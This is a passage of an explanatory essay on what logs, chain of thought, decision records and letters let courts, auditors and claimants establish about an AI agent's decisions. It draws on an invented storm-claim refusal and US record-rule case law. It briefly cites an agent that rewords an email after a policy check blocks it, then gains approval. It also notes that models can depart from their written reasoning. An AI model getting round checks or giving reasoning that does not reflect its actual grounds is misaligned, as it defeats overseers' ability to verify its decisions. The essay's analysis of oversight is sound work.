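# Records of AI agent decisions and what they let a later reviewer establish

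## Who reviews an AI agent's decisions, and from what

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on other systems. It can search a database, run a program, send an email or change a customer's file. Some of these acts are decisions about people, such as refusing an insurance claim or cancelling a grant. If someone disputes such a decision weeks later, the reviewer will not have seen it being made, and there may be no official who remembers the case. The reviewer has to rely on what the run left in logs, databases and letters. What they can establish depends on which of these records exist, what they contain and who wrote them.

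There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The authority instead lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI company Anthropic, focuses on the loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person.

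### How a run produces a decision

A language model only produces text. The harness, the software that runs the agent, turns that text into action by carrying out tool calls, and it usually writes the agent's log. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model works under, and counts tools and environment separately. The broader definition is more useful to a reviewer because it includes the software that keeps the log.

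*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report (Liu, 2026), describes the cycle that an agent harness repeats. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the session history and any retrieved material. The model responds with text, a request for a tool call, or both. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, which may require a person's approval, then carries out the call, adds the result to the session and calls the model again. When the history grows too long, the harness shortens it, often by having a model summarise it, and from then on the model works from the summary. Liu wants institutions to keep these summaries as records. Without them, nobody can tell what information the model was working from late in a long run.

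In an invented case, a homeowner claims 4,200 euros for roof damage after a windy night. Her policy follows the non-binding model terms of GDV, the German insurers' association. These terms, *Allgemeine Wohngebäude Versicherungsbedingungen (VGB 2022)*, define a storm as wind of at least force 8 on the Beaufort scale, or 62 kilometres an hour. If nobody can determine the wind force at the site, the insurer must presume a storm once the policyholder proves either that the wind damaged sound buildings nearby or that her own building was in such good condition that only a storm could have caused the damage.

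The insurer's staff have instructed the agent to check the cover, obtain wind data, apply the clause, decide, and notify the customer. Refusals above 5,000 euros need a claims handler's approval. The harness puts the instructions, the claim form and the clause into the first model call, and the model outputs a request to query a weather service. The nearest station has no data for that night. The model outputs a second request, which returns a peak of 55 kilometres an hour from a station 19 kilometres away. The model compares this with the 62 kilometres an hour at which force 8 begins and concludes that there was no storm. Because the amount is below 5,000 euros, the harness lets the refusal through without a handler's approval. The agent enters the refusal in the claims database and writes to the customer that the policy does not cover the damage because the wind did not reach force 8 that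 night.

A reading from 19 kilometres away may not determine the wind force at the house. If it does not, the homeowner has two ways to prove a storm, and the agent considered neither of them.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system, in use in Australia since July 2025, in which seven agents handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. One agent checks the cover, another checks the weather, and an "audit agent" writes a summary of what all of them decided. A person then makes the payment decision, but depends on that software-written account. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, 49.7% of the company's German pet-insurance claims in 2025 went through with no human step, though not necessarily with agents in the sense used here.

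### What the run leaves behind

The storm-damage run could leave ten traces. An insurer might keep all of them or only two or three.

| Trace | Contents in the storm case | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Instructions, tool list, the 5,000-euro approval rule, version of the clause | The insurer's staff or its software supplier |
| Claim file | Form, photographs of the roof | The homeowner |
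| Event log | Model calls, both weather queries and their results, the approval check, the sending of the letter | The harness |
| Chain of thought | The text in which the model weighs the reading against the clause | The model |
| Stored copy of the model calls | What went into the model and what came out | The model provider |
| Weather service's log | Two requests, with station, time and answer | The weather service |
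| Database entry | "Refused", amount, date | The claims system, from values the agent supplies |
| Letter | The stated reason, perhaps a route for objections | The model |
| Delivery log | Recipient and time | The mail gateway |
| Decision record | Question, material, rule, decider, result | Whoever the insurer assigns, if anyone |

The configuration differs from the other sources because it exists before the run. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that it can show what an agent could do, but that a reviewer needs a record of the run to establish what the agent did. An auditor who finds the 5,000-euro rule in the settings knows that the rule existed, but not whether the harness ever applied it.

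A teaching case that Zhao constructs, about a firm whose agent emails documents, shows why the last column matters. The case has three records, each from a different writer: the agent's own log, the permission server's log, and the mail gateway's delivery log. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation from the chat window, but the permission server has no matching grant. A reviewer with only the agent's log would take that email as approved. Most deployed software doesn't allow this comparison. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the run's record, which limits what the record can prove.

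Four of the traces need exact definitions, since people often treat one as a substitute for another.

An event log is a time-ordered list of what a system did, such as inputs, tool calls and outputs. Its usefulness depends on which details it records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. In the storm case, such a log would hold two lines, each recording a successful call to the weather service. A reader could tell that the agent looked up the weather, but not which stations it queried or that the first had no data. Default settings can produce this gap. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommend logging how many tokens (units of text) went into a model call, but make logging the messages themselves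 opt-in.

A decision record states the question, the material, the rule, the decider and the result of one decision. According to Brandes (2026) in *Record Sufficiency*, a step needs one only if something was unsettled. If inspection or the mechanical application of an agreed rule settles the matter, there is no decision to record and an event log is enough. An event log would have been enough for the refusal if a station next to the house had measured 30 kilometres an hour. But the nearest station gave no reading and the next one was 19 kilometres away, so someone or something had to judge whether its reading counted, and an event log has no natural place for that judgement.

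A statement of reasons is the explanation a decider publishes or gives to the person affected. Here it is the refusal letter. The decider chooses what to include, so the letter can be entirely accurate and still leave out the distance to the station.

The chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, looks like the most direct evidence of why the agent refused, but the insurer may be unable to read it. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how model providers normally withhold the raw text and send the application an encrypted copy, which the application returns unread on the next turn. Even if a harness saves that copy faithfully, the insurer's auditor will see only random-looking characters. Even with the raw text, the auditor would find it difficult to establish whether the reasoning reflects what determined the output.

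### Three reviewers

The standard account of what a reviewer does comes from public administration research. Bovens's 2007 article on European governance, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's actors are people and organisations, so in the storm case the actor is the insurer. The agent can supply material for the insurer's account but has no obligation to give one itself. Bovens also holds that openness is not enough for accountability, because it does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise what is disclosed. An insurer could therefore publish the log of every run and still not be accountable to anyone.

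Courts and audit offices are both forums on this definition, and they want different things from a record.

An auditor tests many decisions against a policy. Under Zhao's method, the auditor fixes four things before anyone opens the logs: the policy and its version, the actions and the period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the insurer, the auditor might test the claim that every storm refusal in March applied version 3 of the clause to a wind reading for the insured address. One authenticated refusal that broke the policy contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every refusal and that each one followed the policy. If a required record is missing and no violation has been found, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor states which record is missing. The auditor therefore needs the same few fields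 for every refusal.

A court tests a single decision against the law, which in an insurance dispute means mainly the contract. The German insurance ombudsman, who handles such disputes out of court, does the same. The Versicherungsombudsmann's *Entscheidung 2371 2002 L* (2017), which did not involve AI, concerned an insurer's refusal to pay after damp spread through a policyholder's house following a storm. Both sides accepted that the wind had reached force 8, but the complaint failed. The ombudsman decided the insurer's liability from the policy terms, which also restrict how the storm must have caused the damage, for instance by acting directly on the insured property. A clear account of the insurer's procedure would not have helped either side, because they disagreed about the cause of the damage and the wording of the policy. A court reviewing a public authority's decision to cancel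 a grant often starts instead with the grounds the authority gave at the time.

The affected person needs to know what to dispute and where. She is not quite a forum in Bovens's sense, because she can question the insurer but cannot pass judgement on it. She has to take the matter to someone who can, so an address and a deadline are as important to her as the reasons for the decision.

A record that serves one of these readers well can be useless to another. An insurer might keep a table with the clause version, wind speed, threshold and result of each refusal. The auditor can sort it in a minute and find that every refusal in March had a wind speed below 62. The homeowner's row, with 55, 62 and "refused", fits this pattern. It doesn't show that the 55 came from somewhere else, which is the fact her case depends on.

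A good refusal letter is more useful to the homeowner than to an auditor. If it names the clause, the weather reading, the station and its distance from the house, and the office that hears objections, the homeowner can object and use photographs of damaged roofs next door as evidence. Even with a thousand such letters, an auditor could not tell whether other claims were refused without a letter, or which version of the clause the harness had loaded.

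The full event log would suit a court best, provided it includes the failed step. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that changes the text of an email after a policy check blocks it, tries again and obtains a person's approval. A log with only the final email cannot show whether the agent followed the rules or got around one. Similarly, a log with only the successful weather query would omit the earlier query that returned nothing, which is the best evidence that nobody had determined the wind force at the house. The homeowner does not have the log. Even if she did, she would have to recognise the importance of one blank response among all the other entries, and she would still not know where to write.

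### Four questions about a record

Reviewers who argue over whether a record is "good" are often asking different questions. Brandes, writing about decision records in general, distinguishes four of these questions.

Software can determine whether a record is well formed by checking that the required fields exist, that none is empty and that the dates are in a possible order. A storm-damage record would pass even if it listed only "weather data" under material, "policy terms" under rule and "customer service" under objections.

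Only a reader can tell whether a record is specific enough to use. Brandes's test is whether someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. He breaks this down into ten questions that a record must answer. The record that cites "weather data" fails because the homeowner cannot tell which reading was used, so she cannot contest it.

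A reviewer cannot establish whether a record is true by studying the record alone. Suppose it names the nearest station, which had no data, as the source of the 55. That record is specific and well formed, so the homeowner has less reason to object to it than to the vague version. To find the error, a reviewer needs something outside the record, such as the weather service's own log of the two requests.

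A record can be specific and true even when the refusal it documents is wrong. Brandes considers this a strength because such a record lets a reviewer find the mistake. He notes that European Union law also separates the adequacy of an institution's reasons from the lawfulness of its decision. A homeowner who reads "55 km/h, station 19 km away, no data for the site" can invoke the second half of the clause the same afternoon. Conversely, if the refusal was correct but the file contains only the words "no storm", the insurer will have to prove its case from other evidence.

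## The record rule: judging a decision on the grounds given when it was made

When a federal agency in the United States cancels a grant or refuses a licence, a reviewing court checks whether the agency decided lawfully. It does not make the decision again, because Congress gave that decision to the agency. Under the record rule, the court relies on the material the agency had when it decided. A companion rule holds the agency to the grounds it gave when it acted. Courts generally refuse to uphold a decision on a post hoc rationalisation, which is a reason the agency supplies later that was not the ground of the decision.

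Most of this review takes place under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which requires courts to set aside arbitrary or capricious agency action and to review "the whole record". The leading cases all concern decisions made by people, including commissioners, cabinet secretaries and bank regulators. But a public agency that lets an AI agent decide will have to defend the decision under the same rules.

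### A better reason that came too late

The ban on later grounds comes from a dispute about share dealing. Between 1937 and 1940, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about 328,000 dollars. Under the last plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about 1.16 million dollars. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had dealt honestly, openly and at a fair price. But it approved the plan only on condition that they gave up the shares at cost plus 4% interest. Its stated ground was that equity, the body of fairness rules developed by courts, already forbade managers to buy the company's shares while such plans were being considered.

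In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC had based its order on the view that courts barred managers from buying their company's stock during a reorganisation. The Supreme Court majority found that courts had never laid down such a rule. The SEC's lawyers also argued that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that the SEC's long experience of reorganisations justified a strict ban. The majority accepted that the SEC might have the power to impose one, but the SEC had not relied on its experience when it made the order. The justices sent the case back because they measured the order by what the SEC had done, "not by what it might have done".

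The majority explained why it treated agencies more strictly than lower courts, whose judgments are upheld on appeal if the result is right and only the reason is wrong. It said an appeal court can supply the missing legal ground itself because deciding questions of law is its job. But whether managers may trade during a reorganisation is a question of policy, which Congress gave to the SEC, so a court that upheld the order on the new ground would be making the SEC's choice for it. The majority added that judges cannot review a decision unless they know the considerations behind it.

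Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the SEC's grounds were clear enough and expected the remand to produce only more words. He was partly right, since the SEC reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. An agency can therefore keep its result and change its reason, but only by making the decision again.

*Chenery* concerned an order about particular people. Courts later extended the principle to general regulations, according to the law review article *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*. In 1946 a challenger had to show that no plausible set of facts could support a regulation, but now the agency has to show that it had a sufficient reason when it acted.

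### What belongs in the record

Unlike the SEC, the Secretary of Transportation wrote no opinion before approving a six-lane motorway through Overton Park in Memphis that would destroy 26 of the park's 342 acres. Federal law barred funding for a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, but the Secretary never stated why the alternatives failed that test. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government filed affidavits prepared for the lawsuit, and two lower courts based their decisions on them.

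The Supreme Court rejected this in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). It held that the Secretary had no duty to make formal findings, but that the affidavits were post hoc rationalisations and were not the "whole record" that the APA requires courts to review. The trial court had to start again from the full file that was before the Secretary when he decided. Because the file alone might not show which factors he had weighed, the trial court could question the officials involved. It could also accept new written findings, but had to view them critically because they too would be partly post hoc rationalisations.

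Two years later the justices reviewed a decision whose stated reasons were brief. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had refused an application to open one in Hartsville, South Carolina. His first letter told the applicants that the factors in support were "not favorable". After a second field examination he wrote that he could not reach a favourable conclusion on need, and listed the deposits of five institutions already serving the area. An appeals court found this explanation too brief to review and ordered a trial with new evidence from both sides.

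In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Supreme Court cancelled that trial. It held that a court should work from the record that already exists and, if it cannot follow the reasons, obtain a further explanation from the agency by affidavit or testimony. The Comptroller had given a ground at the time, however brief, and the courts were to judge his refusal on that ground.

The APA does not define the "whole record". Courts commonly take it to mean everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, including evidence against their decision. Many courts let agencies leave out internal drafts and advice, on the theory that these show how officials deliberated rather than what the decision rests on. The agency compiles the record itself. *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims* (Currey, 2024) describes a strong presumption that review stays within the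 documents the agency submits, and finds that courts and agencies are inconsistent about what goes in. A challenger who suspects a gap can ask the court to order the agency to complete or supplement the record, but usually must do so without seeing what is missing.

Suppose a federal disaster-relief fund, rather than an insurer, had run the storm-damage agent under a regulation with the same wording. The record would include the blank reply from the nearest weather station, because the agent received it before refusing the claim. On the usual test, it would also include the regulation and the distant reading of 55 kilometres an hour. The staff's instructions to the agent are harder to classify. They resemble a caseworkers' manual on applying a rule, which would normally be included, but a one-off prompt is more like an internal email. The agent's chain of thought resembles a junior official's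 draft memo, and a court that followed that analogy could let the fund leave out the only text that compares the reading with the rule.

The presumption that the file is complete is also harder to justify for an agent. When people make a decision, papers tend to accumulate in several offices and several people know about them. When an agent decides, usually only the harness writes to the file, so if it never logged the blank reply, perhaps nobody at the fund would know that anything was missing.

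### Explaining an old reason and adding a new one

*Overton Park* and *Camp* both allow later explanation, so courts need a way to distinguish an explanation from a new ground. The modern statement of the difference comes from an immigration case.

Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) gave about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children temporary protection from removal and access to work permits and certain benefits. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the programme a day after the Attorney General advised that it was unlawful. A trial court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memorandum that left Duke's decision in place, repeated the argument that the programme was unlawful and added several new reasons for ending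 it.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) sets out two lawful courses for an agency in this position. It can explain its reasoning at the time more fully, or it can take a new decision and give whatever reasons it now has. Nielsen had declined to take a new decision, so the Court would consider her memorandum only as an elaboration of Duke's reasons, and most of it bore little relation to them. Duke's own memorandum was inadequate because she had treated the illegality of the benefits as enough to end the protection from removal as well, without considering whether to keep the protection without the benefits. She had also not weighed how far people had come to rely on the programme.

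Justice Kavanaugh disagreed about which document counted. According to a summary of his opinion by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, he would have judged the rescission on Nielsen's memorandum and found it reasonable. His objection has some force, since Nielsen was the head of the department, not a lawyer coming up with reasons in court. The majority replied that she could have had her new reasons considered simply by making a new decision.

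In the relief fund's case, the only ground given in the letter is that the wind did not reach force 8. In court the fund could explain that the reading came from a station 19 kilometres away, but it could not add that the owner had neglected the roof. That may be true, and may even be the better reason, but nobody refused the claim because of it. An affidavit stating that the fund regards stations within 25 kilometres as representative is a harder case. It seems to elaborate on the original ground, but if the log shows only that the model compared the reading of 55 with the threshold of 62, there is no record from the time that anyone or anything considered distance, and a court could fairly call the 25-kilometre rule new.

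A human official can fill that gap by testifying under oath about what they thought. Nobody can do this for an agent. The fund could give the file to the model again and ask why it refused, but the answer would come from another run, possibly on a later version of the model. It would not be part of the original decision, just as Nielsen's memorandum was not part of Duke's. The event log and the stored model calls therefore have to provide the evidence that testimony helped to provide in *Overton Park* and *Camp*.

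Reviewing courts must respect the same limit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) removed the former head of a Michigan bank from office, barred him from banking and fined him 125,000 dollars. An appeals court found two legal errors in the FDIC's reasoning but upheld the sanctions because its own search of the record found enough evidence for them. In *Harry C. Calcutt, III v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023), the Supreme Court reversed without dissent and sent the case back to the agency. It recognised a narrow exception for cases in which the outcome of a new decision is not in doubt, as when the law required the agency to do what it did. The exception did not apply because the FDIC had a choice about the sanctions. An agency whose agent misread the rule therefore cannot count on a judge to uphold the refusal on the ground that the file would have justified it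 anyway.

English courts apply a similar rule but leave judges more discretion in borderline cases. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a family that had left its home in Greece applied to the council for housing as homeless. The council refused, writing that it was not satisfied that the family had suffered the harassment they described. After the family went to court, the deciding officer said instead that they could reasonably have stayed even if their account was true. The Court of Appeal held that a court may admit later evidence to clarify reasons and, exceptionally, to correct or add to them, for example where a typist left out some words. But it should be very cautious about doing so, and should not let the authority replace its reasons with different ones. The court was stricter because the council had a statutory duty to give reasons with its decision. An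 American court would probably have reached the same result.

### What officials really thought

American courts rarely let a challenger who doubts the stated reasons for a decision question the person who gave them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the trial court had let the challengers question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he reached his order, including how much of the record he had read and what he had discussed with subordinates. The Supreme Court held that this should never have happened, because courts do not cross-examine judges about how they reached a judgment and it thought administrators deserved the same respect.

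*Overton Park* restates the rule with its exception. If the agency made findings at the time, a court will inquire into the official's thinking only if the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Questioning the official may be the only way to review a decision made without such findings. Lower courts apply the rule firmly. In *Bank of Commerce of Laredo v. City National Bank of Laredo*, a federal appeals court cited *Morgan* and *Camp* when it refused to let a rival bank question the Comptroller about a charter.

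The best-known use of the exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The first record his department filed fitted this account. Ross then disclosed in a further memorandum that he had been considering the question since soon after taking office, and the department eventually added about 12,000 pages to the record. The added pages showed that Ross's staff had looked for another department to request the question, and that the Justice Department made its request only after they approached it.

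The Supreme Court held that Ross had the power to ask about citizenship and that the evidence before him could support the choice. But it rejected the Voting Rights Act rationale as "contrived" and sent the matter back. The majority accepted that an official may have unstated motives, including political ones, alongside a genuine stated reason. It treated Ross's case as exceptional because the evidence as a whole did not match his explanation.

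Internal correspondence omitted from the first version of the record revealed the pretext. Currey shows that someone who suspects neutral wording hides an unlawful purpose needs documents from outside the record to prove it, but cannot easily get them without evidence of that purpose. For an agent's decision, the equivalent of Ross's emails would be the prompts. A prompt such as "find grounds to refuse this claim" would be strong evidence of pretext even if the letter that followed was entirely accurate.

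*Morgan* may not suit AI agents well. It is meant to protect officials from cross-examination and to preserve respect between branches of government. Reading a log doesn't take up an official's time or expose anyone's private thoughts, unless it contains a person's messages. A court could therefore apply *Morgan* only to the people who instructed the agent or approved its output, and still order the agency to produce the log of the agent's run, though none of the cases above decides the point.

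### Whether the ban is too strict

In *Regents* the Court gave three reasons for requiring a new decision: it makes agencies answerable to the public, gives confidence that the agency's reasons are not "convenient litigating positions", and keeps review orderly. If an agency could change its reasons during a lawsuit, its opponents would have to keep answering new ones. Stack (2007) argues in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that distrust of agency lawyers cannot fully explain the rule, and ties it to the constitutional limits on how Congress may delegate power. An agency that uses delegated power must itself take responsibility for its grounds, and its lawyers cannot do so later on its behalf.

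*Chenery Unmasked* (2012) disputes both the scope and the origin of the ban on later reasons. It argues that judges made the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts, and that the Constitution does not require it. It also argues that the ban should not be categorical, because later reasons are sometimes sensible. According to the paper, courts have responded by "cheating", upholding decisions on late reasons without admitting it, which confuses the law more than an open exception would. The paper proposes a rule of reason instead. This proposal has support from Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, who wrote that if she were to relax any part of reasoned decision-making, it would be this one. She was referring to cases where government counsel offers a winning explanation and everyone knows that the agency would accept it.

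Critics say the ban causes delay. In the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery*, the law professor Thomas Merrill points out that it increases the number of decisions that courts reverse and send back. Ronald Levin, on the same panel, defends the ban as a limit on agency power.

The critics have a reasonable case when human officials make the decision, because a second round that everyone knows will end like the first wastes years. Their case is weaker for AI agents. Wald's exception depends on a shared sense of what the agency would have accepted, which is credible when an expert body has a known policy and its lawyer only states it more clearly. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any result in seconds, so a good reason offered later is very weak evidence of why the agency refused.

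There is also a dispute about how far *Chenery* still applies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so courts now look for the single best reading themselves. Some argue that if judges alone decide what a statute means, it should not matter which reading the agency relied on.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), an advocacy group's account, reports that the federal appeals court in Washington has raised this possibility without deciding it. The case concerned an air-pollution regulation that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 2020. Judge Henderson saw reason to think that *Chenery* no longer applies to pure questions of statutory meaning, but found that the EPA had relied on the best reading anyway. The account also reports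 that a judge in a consumer-finance case held that *Chenery* does not limit the interpretive arguments a court may consider. Another trial judge noted the tension and pointed out that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

Most of the record rule still applies even under the broad version. If a statute governed the relief fund, a court might decide for itself what "storm" means, whatever the agent had assumed. It would still have to ask why the agent treated a wind reading from 19 kilometres away as the wind at the house, because that is a judgement about evidence.

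### Explaining the model, or explaining the decision

American agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). So far, most answers to how the record rule applies to these uses are only proposals. Several appeared in a symposium on the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, nearly all of them about officials who use a language model to help write regulations. Agents that decide individual cases raise some of the same problems and some different ones.

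Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, start from existing case law, which requires an agency that bases a regulation on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and methods and defend them if challenged. They argue that an agency using a language model must therefore explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the output and why it considers the results reliable. They also argue that officials must do some of the reasoning themselves. They criticize a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, which allotted 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-written proposal to repeal regulations. Ascher and Lewis think such cursory approval risks a finding that the agency's reasons were "contrived", the word used in the census case.

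The demand for an explanation of method fits the doctrine because it extends a duty that agencies already have. The argument about rubber stamps is harder to defend under it. If an official signs a text, the reasons in it become the agency's stated grounds, and *Morgan* normally stops a challenger from asking how long the official spent on it. The challengers in *Morgan* wanted to know, among other things, how closely the Secretary had studied the record. DOGE's plan was vulnerable because somebody had written down the 12 minutes. An agency that kept no note of its review times would be harder to challenge, which gives agencies a perverse incentive not to keep one. That is a reason to require such notes by regulation instead of waiting for litigation to expose review times.

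A later essay, Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), adds that the lawyers and policymakers who review a model's output should see the prompts. Models tend to give the answers users want, and a reviewer can't tell from the answer alone that the prompt was leading. Ascher recommends this as good practice and expressly does not suggest that courts could enforce it. But if reviewers read the prompts before signing, the prompts become material that the deciders considered, and a challenger would have a good argument under the ordinary test that they belong in the record.

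In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude argue that courts should look harder at an agency's use of AI where Congress left the agency broad, value-laden choices, where AI did substantive work such as drafting or analysis, and where the subject affects rights or safety. They would be far more suspicious of an agency that asked a model to draft a rule from the comments and past rulemakings than of one that used it to summarise documents for an expert or find a fact together with its source. Courts could sometimes reject the drafting use altogether.

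The sliding scale is compatible with arbitrariness review, which already depends heavily on the facts. Its first factor departs from normal practice, because courts usually give agencies more latitude where Congress gave them broad authority. Orbea and Froude answer that broad authority brings a duty to use AI with more care. A court can apply their second factor, the work the AI did, only if the record describes that work, since a finished regulation looks the same whether a model summarised the comments or wrote the text. The relief fund would face strict review under their test, because its agent made the whole decision.

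Coglianese's *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* explains why a chatbot's answer cannot be the sole basis of a regulation. When asked about the national air-quality standard for ozone, ChatGPT recommended lowering it from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave plausible reasons. An EPA administrator who relied only on that answer would lose in court. The model had predicted likely words from existing text without comparing how different limits would affect people's health, and the agency's record would not show that anyone else had made that comparison.

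Coglianese accepts that an agency may rely on an AI tool if it can show that the tool performs a repeatable task better than people do, and he thinks that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would probably be arbitrary. Showing this requires many similar cases with known answers, which the EPA lacks because it sets essentially one national standard per pollutant. Claims and grants number in the thousands. If the fund tested its agent on old storm claims and found that it was right 97% of the time, that result would justify using the agent. Under *Chenery*, however, it would not supply the ground for refusing one homeowner, who may be in the other 3%. The court would still need a reason concerning her roof and the wind that night.

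Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, asks whether a model's chain of thought could count as the reason given for a decision. In Ping's view, a government AI tool has to use the evidence accurately, explain its decisions in enough detail for someone to replicate them, and give explanations that match the process it followed. The last requirement comes from *Chenery*'s ban on after-the-fact justification. Prompting a model to reason step by step looked promising in early studies, but Ping concludes that it is not good enough yet. Models sometimes depart from their reasoning at the last step, and the written steps can make invented facts harder to detect. Users also tend to trust plausible explanations.

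The model writes its chain of thought before the result, so it is not an after-the-fact text like the *Overton Park* affidavits. On fidelity, Ping asks for more than courts have asked of people. *Chenery* ties the agency to the grounds it disclosed, and *Morgan* makes it hard to find out whether those grounds moved the official. Courts mostly accept a reason that the official was willing to sign at the time and that the file supports. If an official read an agent's reasoning and adopted it, that reasoning could serve as the agency's ground. Where the agent acts alone, as in the storm case, no official has adopted the reasoning, and a court would have more cause to ask whether the text reflects what determined the output. The court may not reach that question if the fund holds the reasoning only in encrypted form.

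### A dossier on the system

Caputo argues that requiring agencies to explain individual AI outputs in terms judges can follow invites post hoc rationalisation and shows only that the agency can tell a good story. He instead proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record whenever an agency adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The level of detail would depend on the stakes. The table applies his suggested elements to the relief fund.

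| Element of the dossier | What it could tell a court about the storm refusal |
|---|---|
| Identity, scope and role of the system | Whether the agent could refuse a claim without a person |
| Data provenance | Which weather sources the agent was meant to use |
| Performance evaluation | How often it wrongly refused storm claims in tests |
| Stress testing | Whether testers tried claims with no local reading |
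| Monitoring plan | What rise in refusals would prompt a check |
| Explainability and traceability outputs | Whether the fund can retrieve the reading behind one refusal |
| Change log | Which version of the system was running |
| Governance | Which official answers for the system |
| Procurement and vendor limits | Whether the supplier's contract restricts disclosure |

An agency would also have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever it made a "material" change to the model, meaning one that significantly alters outcomes, reasoning or the groups affected. Caputo reasons that an update that changes who qualifies for a benefit in substance amends the rule.

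Under the second half of the plan, "deference to audit", courts would presume the technical components of an agency's action to be reasonable if the agency had produced the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed, and could use the evidence in the dossier to look for one. Courts would be more sceptical when reviewing agencies that skipped the audit.

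Measured against the cases, the dossier's main strength is its timing. The agency writes it before any dispute, so nobody can dismiss it as a litigating position, and the change log would let a court see whether a later rerun used the same system as the original decision. It would also meet most of Ascher and Lewis's demand for an account of model choice and validation. Its weakness is that nearly every row in the table describes the system rather than the refusal. The sixth element comes closest to the individual case, but it only requires the agency to document which explanations are available and their known limits, so a dossier could be complete even when nobody can state the ground for a refusal.

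Deference to audit would conflict with *Chenery* and *Calcutt* if a court upheld a refusal because the audit was good. The fund refused the claim because of the wind, so a court has to judge the refusal on the wind. Caputo's presumption is narrower, since it covers only technical components, and it resembles the presumption of regularity that officials already enjoy. *Overton Park* holds that this presumption does not shield a decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". Deference to audit can coexist with the record rule if courts use the audit to decide whether the fund could reasonably use this agent, and a separate record of the run to establish why the fund refused this claim. Caputo also asks for something close to such a record, in the form of explanations to claimants that cite specific evidence, with someone checking the citations against the file. Courts could not easily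 impose the whole scheme, because the Supreme Court has long barred them from adding procedures that the APA does not require, so it would need legislation or agencies' own rules.

He also considers what should happen when a court finds a flaw in a system that has decided masses of claims. Cancelling every decision could leave millions of people in limbo, many of them unaffected by the flaw, so he would often send the matter back while leaving the decisions in force. The burden of such a remand is part of what makes officials at a human agency reconsider. The SEC took years over its second *Chenery* order. The relief fund, by contrast, could rerun its agent on every refused claim overnight and attach new reasons to the same results. These would formally be new decisions, which *Regents* allows. Whether they involved any new consideration would depend on what an official had changed in the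 agent's instructions, data or model before the second run, and the court would need the records of both runs to find out.

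## Reasons owed to the person affected

The homeowner with the damaged roof has only the insurer's letter to help her decide whether to object, whereas a court reviewing a decision can call for the file. Several laws specify what a decision-maker must tell someone in her position, but they apply to different decision-makers and require very different amounts of detail.

### Two letters about the same roof

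The insurer could truthfully send her this letter:

> Thank you for your claim of 4,200 euros, which we have examined carefully. Your policy covers storm damage only under the conditions in the policy terms. The weather data available to us do not satisfy these conditions, so we cannot pay your claim. You can contact customer service with any questions.

It could also send this one:

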